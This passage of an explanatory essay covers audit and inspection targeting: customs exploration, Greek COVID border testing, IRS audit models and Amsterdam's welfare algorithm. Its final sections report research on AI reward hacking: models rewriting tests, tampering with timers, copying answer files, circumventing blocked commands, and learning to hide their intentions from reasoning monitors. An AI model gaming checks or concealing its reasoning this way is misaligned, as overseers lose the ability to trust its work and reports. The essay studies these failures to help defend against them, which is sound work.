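In country T, random inspection more than tripled the revenue. The random inspections covered only 1% of all imports, so they can't have collected much themselves. The gain came from what the model learned from them. Trade in country T changed quickly. For one group of goods, a country that had supplied very little in 2015 became the dominant source from 2017. A model trained only on the imports it had flagged missed such changes, and in the last year of Mai and colleagues' simulation its hit rate was no better than that of random selection.

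Mai and colleagues built a method that adjusts the share of inspections chosen at random according to the model's recent hit rate and how far new declarations differ from those of the past four weeks. Its advantage was especially clear with new importers. In country T, it collected 13.2% of the revenue available from them, compared with 1.1% for the rule with no random inspections.

Kim and colleagues found that random inspections did no harm in the stable countries, but Mai and colleagues found that they did. In country M, the adaptive method collected about 9% less revenue over the whole period than pure exploitation. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Mai and colleagues inspected only 2% of country M's imports, about as many items as there were frauds. Kim and colleagues inspected 10%, six times as many items as there were frauds, so they could use a few inspections for random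 checks and still have enough left to find the frauds.

Even where exploration helped, the benefit could take years to appear. In country C, the rule with no random inspections did best until 2018, when the rule with a 20% random share overtook it. An official judged on the first two years would have had good reason to cancel the experiment.

### Testing travelers at the Greek border

Both customs studies were simulations. Greece used exploration in earnest in the summer of 2020, when it could test only about 17% of arriving households for COVID-19. A system called Eva chose whom to test at 40 points of entry from August 6 to November 1. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in Nature in 2021, describe how it worked:

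1. Travelers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, and Eva grouped them into types, mostly by country of origin.
2. It estimated the infection rate of each type from recent tests.
3. It gave most tests to the types with high estimated rates and some to types whose rates were uncertain.
4. Laboratories returned results within two days, and Eva updated its estimates.

Only about 2 in 1,000 travelers tested positive, so it was hard to estimate a country's rate from a small sample. If 100 people from one country had all tested negative, the true rate there could still have been around 3%, or 15 times the average.

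Bastani and colleagues used inverse-probability weighting to estimate what other policies would have found. In the peak season, Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as purely random testing would have. It caught 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on public statistics, such as reported cases per head, would have. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio for random testing fell to 1.36.

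These are impressive results for targeting, but neither comparison isolates the value of exploration. That would require comparing Eva with a version that tested only the types with the highest current estimates. Bastani and colleagues argue that such a version would soon have had no recent data on types with moderate rates and would have missed a sudden outbreak among them. That is plausible for a disease that spread so quickly, and it matches what happened in country T. Greece also used the estimates to decide which countries' travelers should show a negative test before departure, which kept out additional infected travelers equal to about 6.7% of the number Eva caught.

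Exploration can also go too far. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper on the system's design by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes a problem caused by the two-day wait for test results. An ordinary algorithm would keep sending tests to an uncertain type until results arrived, perhaps using thousands when a few dozen would be enough. Eva instead reduced its measure of uncertainty as soon as it assigned a test, without waiting for the result.

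### When a successful model appears to fail

Random cases can also protect a good system from a misleading evaluation. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates in the Presence of Label Selection* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studied models that predict the results of three common blood tests. When a model predicts a result with high confidence, it alerts the doctor that the test is probably unnecessary. If the doctor cancels the test, the hospital never learns whether the prediction was right.

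The records then contain only the cases that were difficult for the model, which is another instance of selective labels. In simulations based on Stanford patient records, this lowered the models' apparent AUROC by up to 20%. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A hospital might shut down a useful model because of such a drop.

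The proposed remedy is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random. Suppose a model would flag 800 of 1,000 orders and the hospital withholds 5% of those alerts. About 40 of the flagged tests go ahead, and each counts as 20 in the evaluation. In the simulations, this weighting recovered the models' true performance. The alerts that doctors already ignore would be a poor substitute, because a doctor may have a reason that isn't in the records. Withholding an alert also does little harm, since it leads at worst to a blood test that the doctor had already ordered.

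### Why exploration looks wasteful

Some Greek officials at first considered Eva's exploratory tests a waste. Bastani and colleagues persuaded them otherwise with a chart showing the range of plausible infection rates for each type of traveler, so officials could see which types might be much riskier than estimated.

Partial data can make people even more reluctant to explore. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment in which people searched among options of unknown value. When people were given accurate data about an option that was fairly good but not the best, they explored less and could end up worse off than with no data.

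Suppose, for example, that an office handles five kinds of case. One yields $10,000 per inspection, one yields $4,000 and three yield nothing, but nobody knows which is which. Every kind has the same expected yield, $2,800, so trying a new one costs nothing. If a report then identifies the $4,000 kind, the other four average $2,500, and each try seems to cost $1,500. An inspector judged on the next case will keep choosing the $4,000 kind. But over 100 inspections, the office would collect about $985,000 on average by searching for the best kind and then sticking with it, compared with $400,000 from the $4,000 kind.

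The objection from honest taxpayers is harder to answer with data. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, more than half of the purely random audits ended with no change. A 10% random share added only about 11 no-change audits to every 600. But a research audit burdens a taxpayer much more than an ordinary letter does. Henderson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing can make people less compliant afterward, so a program meant to measure compliance might reduce it.

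Examiners' time has also become scarcer. IRS audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. A manager who has lost a quarter of a team will struggle to justify spending a week on a return that nobody suspects. But the roughly 4,000 research audits for tax year 2021 were less than 1% of the audits the IRS closes in a year, so abolishing them would free relatively little capacity.

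### The IRS's AI-chosen research sample

The IRS has tried to make its research audits less wasteful by using AI models to help choose which returns to audit. For 2019, it selected 4,000 returns with the new method and another 4,000 with the old one, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. It used only the new method for the next sample, which had about 1,500 returns.

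Returns with large errors contribute most to the variance of an estimate, so auditing more of them can make the estimate more precise with fewer audits. But a return that was certain to be selected represents only itself. If the 2,500 high-scoring returns in the 2021 sample were certain to be selected, any estimate for everyone else depends on the 1,500 random ones. The models are also likely to give low scores to returns with the kinds of evasion that earlier audits missed. Each of these returns would have a small chance of selection but a large weight if selected, so a single one could change the estimate substantially.

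Outsiders can check such a design only if the agency records how it works. GAO found in 2024 that the IRS had not finished documenting which models it had considered, how it had set the risk levels used to group returns, or how to split the data when running the models. Without those records, a new team might not be able to reproduce the sample or calculate the weights correctly.

By August 2025 the IRS had filled most of these gaps, but it had not documented a process for validating the models. Officials said that work was on hold because of competing priorities. The lack of a validation process is the most important remaining gap, because validation would show whether the models predict well enough to decide who goes into the sample. The problem extends beyond research audits. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report that found hundreds of uses of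 AI at the IRS, some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk.

### When exploration repays its cost

A rough test is whether

q × g × n > C.

C is the return an office gives up by exploring, q is the chance that exploring reveals a better kind of case, g is the extra return per inspection from that kind, and n is the number of later inspections that can use the discovery. If an office makes 50 random inspections and gives up $2,000 on each, C is $100,000. If q is 10% and g is $5,000, exploring pays when n is more than 200.

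When trade or disease patterns shift, old knowledge goes out of date and q rises, as in country T, but new discoveries also go out of date sooner, so n falls. Eva discarded test results after 16 days, so collecting them was worthwhile only because the system could act on them within two. An office that takes three years to retrain its model should expect less from exploring a fast-changing field.

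How much an office should explore also depends on how much it already knows. Wei shows that a decision maker who values future gains should be most lenient toward a group when there are few results for it, and become stricter as results accumulate. An inspection office should therefore explore new kinds of case more than familiar ones, but keep some random inspections of familiar kinds if their risk can change.

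Exploration is less useful when a noisy model already spreads inspections widely, as in the IRS simulation, or when inspectors can't recognize the violation, as with the foreign accounts that random audits missed. It can't raise revenue if nobody acts on the results, because n is then zero. The IRS had learned from its research audits that people who run their own businesses were one of the largest sources of unpaid tax, but GAO found that the agency's plan for spending tens of billions of dollars in new funding did not address them.

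## Whether corrected targets and added limits hold up in use

An office that knows where its selection rule fails can correct the target or add limits on what the rule may choose. Most evidence for these repairs comes from simulations on old data. Real use is a harder test because budgets and staff change during the repair, and an optimizer may meet a new limit as easily as it raised the old score.

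### Rules about who gets audited

Black and colleagues tested several limits on the random forest that predicted the probability of an error. Left alone, that model assigned no audits to the top fifth of incomes. The researchers imposed one of four conditions on it:

- Demographic parity: every tenth of the income scale has the same audit rate.
- Equal true positive rates: people who understated their tax by more than $200 have the same chance of an audit at every income.
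- Equalized odds: the same is true of people who understated their tax and, separately, of people who did not.
- Monotonicity: the audit rate never falls as income rises.

| Condition | Understated tax found | No-change rate | Cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $80 million |
| Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% | $70 million |
| Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% | $150 million |
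| Equalized odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% | $150 million |
| Monotonicity | $3.00 billion | 4.0% | $100 million |

The requirements for equal true positive rates and equalized odds cut the money found by about 80% and nearly doubled the cost of the audits, yet didn't produce the fairness they were meant to guarantee. The researchers imposed the first three conditions during training, so the conditions applied to the model's predictions for everyone, but the agency audits only the 0.644% of returns with the highest scores.

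Suppose a model flags 50 of 100 low-income returns and 50 of 100 high-income returns as probably wrong, which satisfies demographic parity. If the office can do only ten audits and picks the returns with the ten highest scores, and those are all low-income returns, every audit still goes to the low-income group.

The researchers instead imposed monotonicity on the final list of audits, so it held exactly. This reduced the money found by only $50 million, or about $70 million once the more expensive audits are counted. But the solution met the condition by auditing every income tenth from the fourth upward at the same rate. That is the lowest rate the rule allows at the top, and it kept as many audits as possible in the fourth tenth.

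Changing the target to dollar amounts had a much larger effect. It more than tripled the money found and shifted audits toward higher-income taxpayers without any added limit. A limit on the audit list is a reasonable way to protect something the target leaves out, such as an even spread of the burden, but it can't make a model predict dollar amounts that its target doesn't measure.

### What the IRS changed

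The IRS acknowledged in 2023 that its selection of EITC returns produced racial disparities and began to change its methods. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a review by the Treasury inspector general, describes three changes to how the agency selects returns.

The first was a new scoring model for tax returns filed in 2024, which still runs within the Dependent Database. Werfel, then head of the IRS, explained in the *Commissioner Werfel Letter on Audit Disparity Issues* that the new model changes how the IRS uses information about where children live. He wrote that tests suggested it would raise the return on each audit and reduce the disparities.

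The other two changes were pilots. One, which the IRS expected to start in fiscal 2025, replaces the Dependent Database's rules for checking eligibility with machine learning. The other, which began in August 2024, looks for overstated business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or similar credits. It follows up Elzayn and colleagues' finding that focusing on total underreporting would bring in more money and reverse the racial gap.

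The second pilot is a weak test of that finding because it audits only by mail, with letters about expenses. The simulated gains came largely from hidden business income that examiners had found in full research audits. If the pilot turns up little, the IRS won't know whether the target was wrong or the mail audits missed the hidden income.

The agency also did fewer EITC audits. These are the audits started by the division that handles most of them:

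| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 |
| Total | 248,133 | 246,628 |

EITC audits fell by 53%, but the division's total number of audits barely changed. Nearly all of the audits it planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000, so the change mostly shifted audits from one group of ordinary taxpayers to another and did little by itself to increase audits of the rich.

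### No measure of success

TIGTA found that the IRS had set no goal for reducing the disparities. The IRS planned to wait until most of the audits had closed and then estimate the racial makeup of the people it had audited, but it had not decided how to use the result.

The choice of measure could decide whether the reform looks like a success. Suppose the IRS started from the audit rates that Elzayn and colleagues estimated for EITC claimants in 2014, cut both by 53% and changed nothing about how it chose returns:

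| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | 3.00% | 1.41% |
| Other claimants | 1.04% | 0.49% |
| Difference | 1.96 points | 0.92 points |
| Ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The difference in audit rates more than halved, but the ratio still showed Black claimants to be almost three times as likely to face an audit. Because an official could accurately report either result, the agency should have chosen its measure before it saw the results.

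A Treasury advisory group wrote in September 2024 that the changes were promising but that it could not tell from the available data whether they would work. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) also attributes part of the original problem to the way outside pressure to reduce overpayments influenced how IRS staff set up the algorithms. If that is right, a new model may gradually return to targeting credit claims while the pressure remains.

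The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. Werfel had promised to publish the pilots' results, and the agency expected the first results on business expenses in June 2025, but it does not appear to have published them.

### A model that found more money and stalled

In another pilot, the IRS has been developing a model to select individual returns for audit since about 2020. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reports that in tests, the returns the model selected brought in more dollars per hour of audit work but also had a higher no-change rate. IRS managers had not decided whether to use the model.

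This is the trade-off that Black and colleagues' simulations predicted. In February 2024 the commissioner had told Congress that AI could reduce the number of audits that end in no change. The new model failed by that standard, though it succeeded on money per hour. The test results already agree, so more testing can't settle the matter, and someone has to decide how many needless audits to accept for a given amount of revenue.

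A related model, already in use, picks out the issues on a return that an examiner should look at. People used to do this by hand, and the IRS moved 14 of them to audit work, where it estimated they would bring in $26.1 million more a year. That gain comes from freeing staff, so it would occur even if the model chose issues no better than they did.

Both models look for unusual relationships between the entries on a return and do not learn from past audits. This avoids the problem of selective labels, but an unusual return can still be correct. TIGTA therefore recommended feeding audit results back into the models. If audits of an issue repeatedly find nothing wrong, for example, the model should stop suggesting it.

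That would correct obvious mistakes, but it could bring back the feedback loop. An issue that examiners rarely understand would look unproductive, and the model would learn to avoid it. The IRS would need some random audits by capable examiners to tell a harmless issue from a neglected one.

The agency also could not show whether its new models worked better than the old methods. It introduced a model for mid-sized companies in March 2021 and spent $3.9 million on contracts to develop and manage it. Four years later, the division that used the model had no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out. The IRS had tested its models before introducing them, either on past audits or in pilots with random samples and comparison groups, but it did not continue such comparisons afterward.

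### Reform during staff cuts

The reforms depended partly on money that Congress later took back. A 2022 law gave the IRS $79.4 billion, and by March 2025 Congress had cut that amount to $37.6 billion. Plans to raise the audit rate for large partnerships from 0.1% to 1% became unrealistic.

The number of IRS staff working on audits and collection fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025. The agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals that year, and the drop was almost as large, 27%, for people with incomes above $400,000.

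The staffing cuts affected some of the work most needed to put a corrected target into practice. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the division for small businesses and the self-employed, which would have to pursue much of the hidden business income, started no new audits from March to September 2025. The research unit, which estimates the race of audited taxpayers and helped build the selection models, lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

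Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The increase doesn't show that audits have recovered, because most enforcement revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, and audits can take years to bring in money.

So much changed at once that comparing audits before and after 2024 can't isolate the effect of the new scoring model. The IRS could still measure that effect by randomly assigning returns to the old or new model within the same year, so that both groups would face the same shortage of examiners.

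### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran the kind of trial that the IRS has mostly avoided, and the model performed poorly. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to identify welfare applications that needed investigation, with fewer needless investigations than its caseworkers produced. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

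The safeguards were extensive. The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features. It consulted outside experts and a council that included welfare recipients, who objected to the whole idea. Caseworkers would investigate the applications the software flagged.

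Even so, early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training, and the disparity in the tests shrank. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

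The developers had balanced the model using records of past investigations, which covered only people someone had already chosen to investigate. A correction fitted to those people may not work for the next year's applicants. Similarly, Black and colleagues' fairness conditions failed because they held for one set of returns and the agency audited a different set.

The Amsterdam pilot is better evidence for testing fraud models on live cases before relying on them than for the claim that fair models are impossible, because it was one pilot in one city. Amsterdam lost some money and effort, while Michigan and Australia discovered their errors after accusing tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

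### Telling a model not to cheat

Developers of AI systems can ask a system not to cheat, which no tax agency can do with its software. METR tried this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). BlueDot, which published an attempt to repeat one of METR's tasks, says the task was to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster without changing the model it produces. A system can cheat by exploiting how the test measures the result.

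Rogero reproduces METR's results for one task with different instructions added.

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The smallest number of attempts that could give all these percentages is 20 for each instruction. With 20 attempts each, the best two instructions reduced hacking from 16 attempts to 14, which could easily be chance, as could the rise to 19. A large improvement is still unlikely, because 14 in 20 would be an unlikely result if the true rate were below about 45%.

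Instructions may work better on other models and tasks. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban reduced but didn't end cheating in their games. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so developers should include one, but they shouldn't count it as a safeguard until they have measured its effect on the model they plan to use.

### Closing the loopholes

If a model ignores the rule, a developer can remove the opportunity to break it. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests and environments reduce reward hacking, and stronger verifiers have a similar effect.

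Whether closing a loophole works depends on how much effort the next one takes. In Thaman's log search, an honest solution took about eight commands and copying the answer file took two. If the developer deletes the file and the next-best cheat takes 20 commands, honest work is easier. But on a harder task that takes 40 commands to solve honestly, the 20-command cheat is still easier.

Models do try other loopholes when one is closed. When the Qwen team blocked some commands that reached GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried others to get around the block. Rogero describes a pattern in which models that can't find leaked answers on the web turn to the test's source code and then to copies on other sites, and the attack on Hugging Face was the extreme case of this pattern.

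Closing loopholes therefore works well against exploits that take little effort, which are probably most of them. It also keeps training from reinforcing the blocked hacks, because a hack that never succeeds in training earns no reward.

### Giving permission during training

Developers use inoculation prompting on the assumption that some loopholes will remain. During training, they tell the model that hacking the reward is acceptable. They do this to prevent wider damage, because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to hack also became more deceptive on other tasks.

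A model may rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. If its instructions asked for an honest solution, rewarding the hack strengthens both the habit of hacking tests and the habit of disobeying instructions when doing so is rewarded. If the instructions allowed the hack, the reward strengthens only test hacking. The developers then remove the permission before releasing the model. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, this method prevented hacking from spreading to other kinds of misbehavior, even though the model still learned to hack.

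The method also shows developers where their verifiers are weak, because the model has no incentive to hide the weaknesses it finds. But Rogero notes that researchers have a poor understanding of why it works and have found gaps in it. One concern is that misbehavior may seem to disappear, then return when part of a request resembles the training. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend the method as one layer of defense among several. It would be a poor choice for a developer mainly worried about the hacking itself.

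### Penalizing the visible signs

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning often reveals when they are exploiting the reward. In Thaman's benchmark, models explicitly justified 72% of their exploits in their reasoning. A second model can read this reasoning and flag suspicious parts. The obvious next step is to subtract reward whenever it flags something.

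Penalizing the hacks that a model discusses openly can backfire. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Four are honest and fail, two are hacks it discusses openly, and two are hacks it doesn't mention. Every hack passes the tests and earns 1, but the penalty subtracts 1 from the open ones, leaving them with 0.

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest failures | 0 | −0.25 |
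| Two open hacks | 0 | −0.25 |
| Two silent hacks | 1 | +0.75 |

When a developer penalizes open hacks, training makes silent hacking more likely and everything else less likely, including honest effort. Baker and colleagues found this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), where models trained against a monitor could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking. A developer who counted only the open hacks would think the penalty had worked.

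Penalties on actions are safer, because a model has to change what it does to avoid them. According to Rogero, the Qwen team found that monitoring and penalizing particular patterns of activity reduced hacking without eliminating it. But a model can learn to avoid the penalized patterns and cheat in some other way, so a developer needs a test that isn't used in the penalty.

### Limiting the search itself

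All these repairs leave the optimizer maximizing its score. Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted way of behaving, such as what human programmers usually do. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and chooses at random from the options it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

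In this invented example, an AI system has to speed up a program and has five options. Its score is the speed that a timer reports.

| Option | Base probability | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the code | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Store repeated results | 30% | 2 | 2 |
| Use a faster algorithm | 19% | 3 | 3 |
| Rewrite the slow parts | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Tamper with the timer | 1% | 10 | −10 |

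A maximizer always tampers with the timer. With q = 20%, the quantilizer keeps all of the 1% for tampering, all of the 10% for the rewrite and 9 of the 19 points for the faster algorithm. Dividing each by 20% gives probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%. Other values of q work the same way:

| q | Chance of tampering | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates people) | 1% | 2.07 | 1.87 |
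| 50% | 2% | 2.94 | 2.54 |
| 20% | 5% | 3.85 | 2.85 |
| 5% | 20% | 5.20 | 1.20 |
| 1% (always takes the top score) | 100% | 10.00 | −10.00 |

The average score keeps rising as q shrinks, while the true value peaks and then collapses. The method's advantage is a guarantee about how bad the collapse can be. If b(x) is the base probability of option x, the quantilizer chooses x with a probability of at most b(x)/q. Summing over all options gives

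expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q,

where harm is any cost that can't be negative. This holds even if the designer has no idea which options are harmful. With q = 20%, the system does at most five times the harm that people already do.

Even a fivefold increase in tampering may still be too much. If tampering were worth −50 instead of −10, the average true value at q = 20% would fall to 0.85, below the 1.47 from imitating people. A cautious designer would then prefer q = 50%. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions, so a system that tampers 5% of the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 decisions.

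The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, so the method needs a trustworthy source of behavior. A model that has already learned to cheat is unsuitable. METR's test model hacked in 80% of its attempts. If a developer used that model as the base and its hacks scored highest, the top 20% would consist entirely of hacks.

The common technique of drawing several answers from a model and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. With five draws from the table above, the chance of tampering is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, close to the quantilizer's 5%. Developers can also stop training early, before the true reward begins to fall. Either way, they deliberately accept a lower score, and they still need some outside measure to decide how much lower.

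### Checks for designers

Several of these repairs looked successful by the measure their designers first used. A designer can catch many such errors with fairly simple checks, some of which need only existing records. For example, GAO advised the IRS to recalculate its no-change rate without audits that ended by default, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*. Other checks require live cases or a test hidden from the optimizer.

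| Check | Failure it detects | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same model on a second target and compare the cases it selects | Wrong target | Low, if the records include amounts | Strong in simulation: Black and colleagues found over three times as much money |
| Recalculate the hit rate without people who didn't reply | Silence counted as a violation | Very low; tracing a sample of them costs more | Up to 75% of EITC mail audits in one study involved missing or insufficient replies |
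| Follow findings through review and appeal | False findings | Months of delay and some staff time | Michigan reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by software alone |
| Inspect a small random share of cases | Problems missing from the records | Lost findings and a burden on honest people | Mixed: large gains in one customs simulation, little or none in others |
| Assign live cases at random to the old rule and the new one | A repair that works only on old data | A pilot, and a measure of success chosen beforehand | Amsterdam's live pilot exposed errors that earlier tests had missed, though it was a single case |
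| Score results with a held-out check | A rising score without better work | Extra computing or expert time | Good: Mahmoud and colleagues found large gaps between the verifier and an outside panel |
| Plant loopholes and cases with known answers | Cheating or errors that inspectors overlook | Time to build them; covers only known types | Good for the planted types: Roth and colleagues found that rates differ greatly by type |
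| Compare what a model does with the reasoning it writes | Shortcuts it no longer mentions | Review of full activity records | Baker and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor could learn to hide their intentions |
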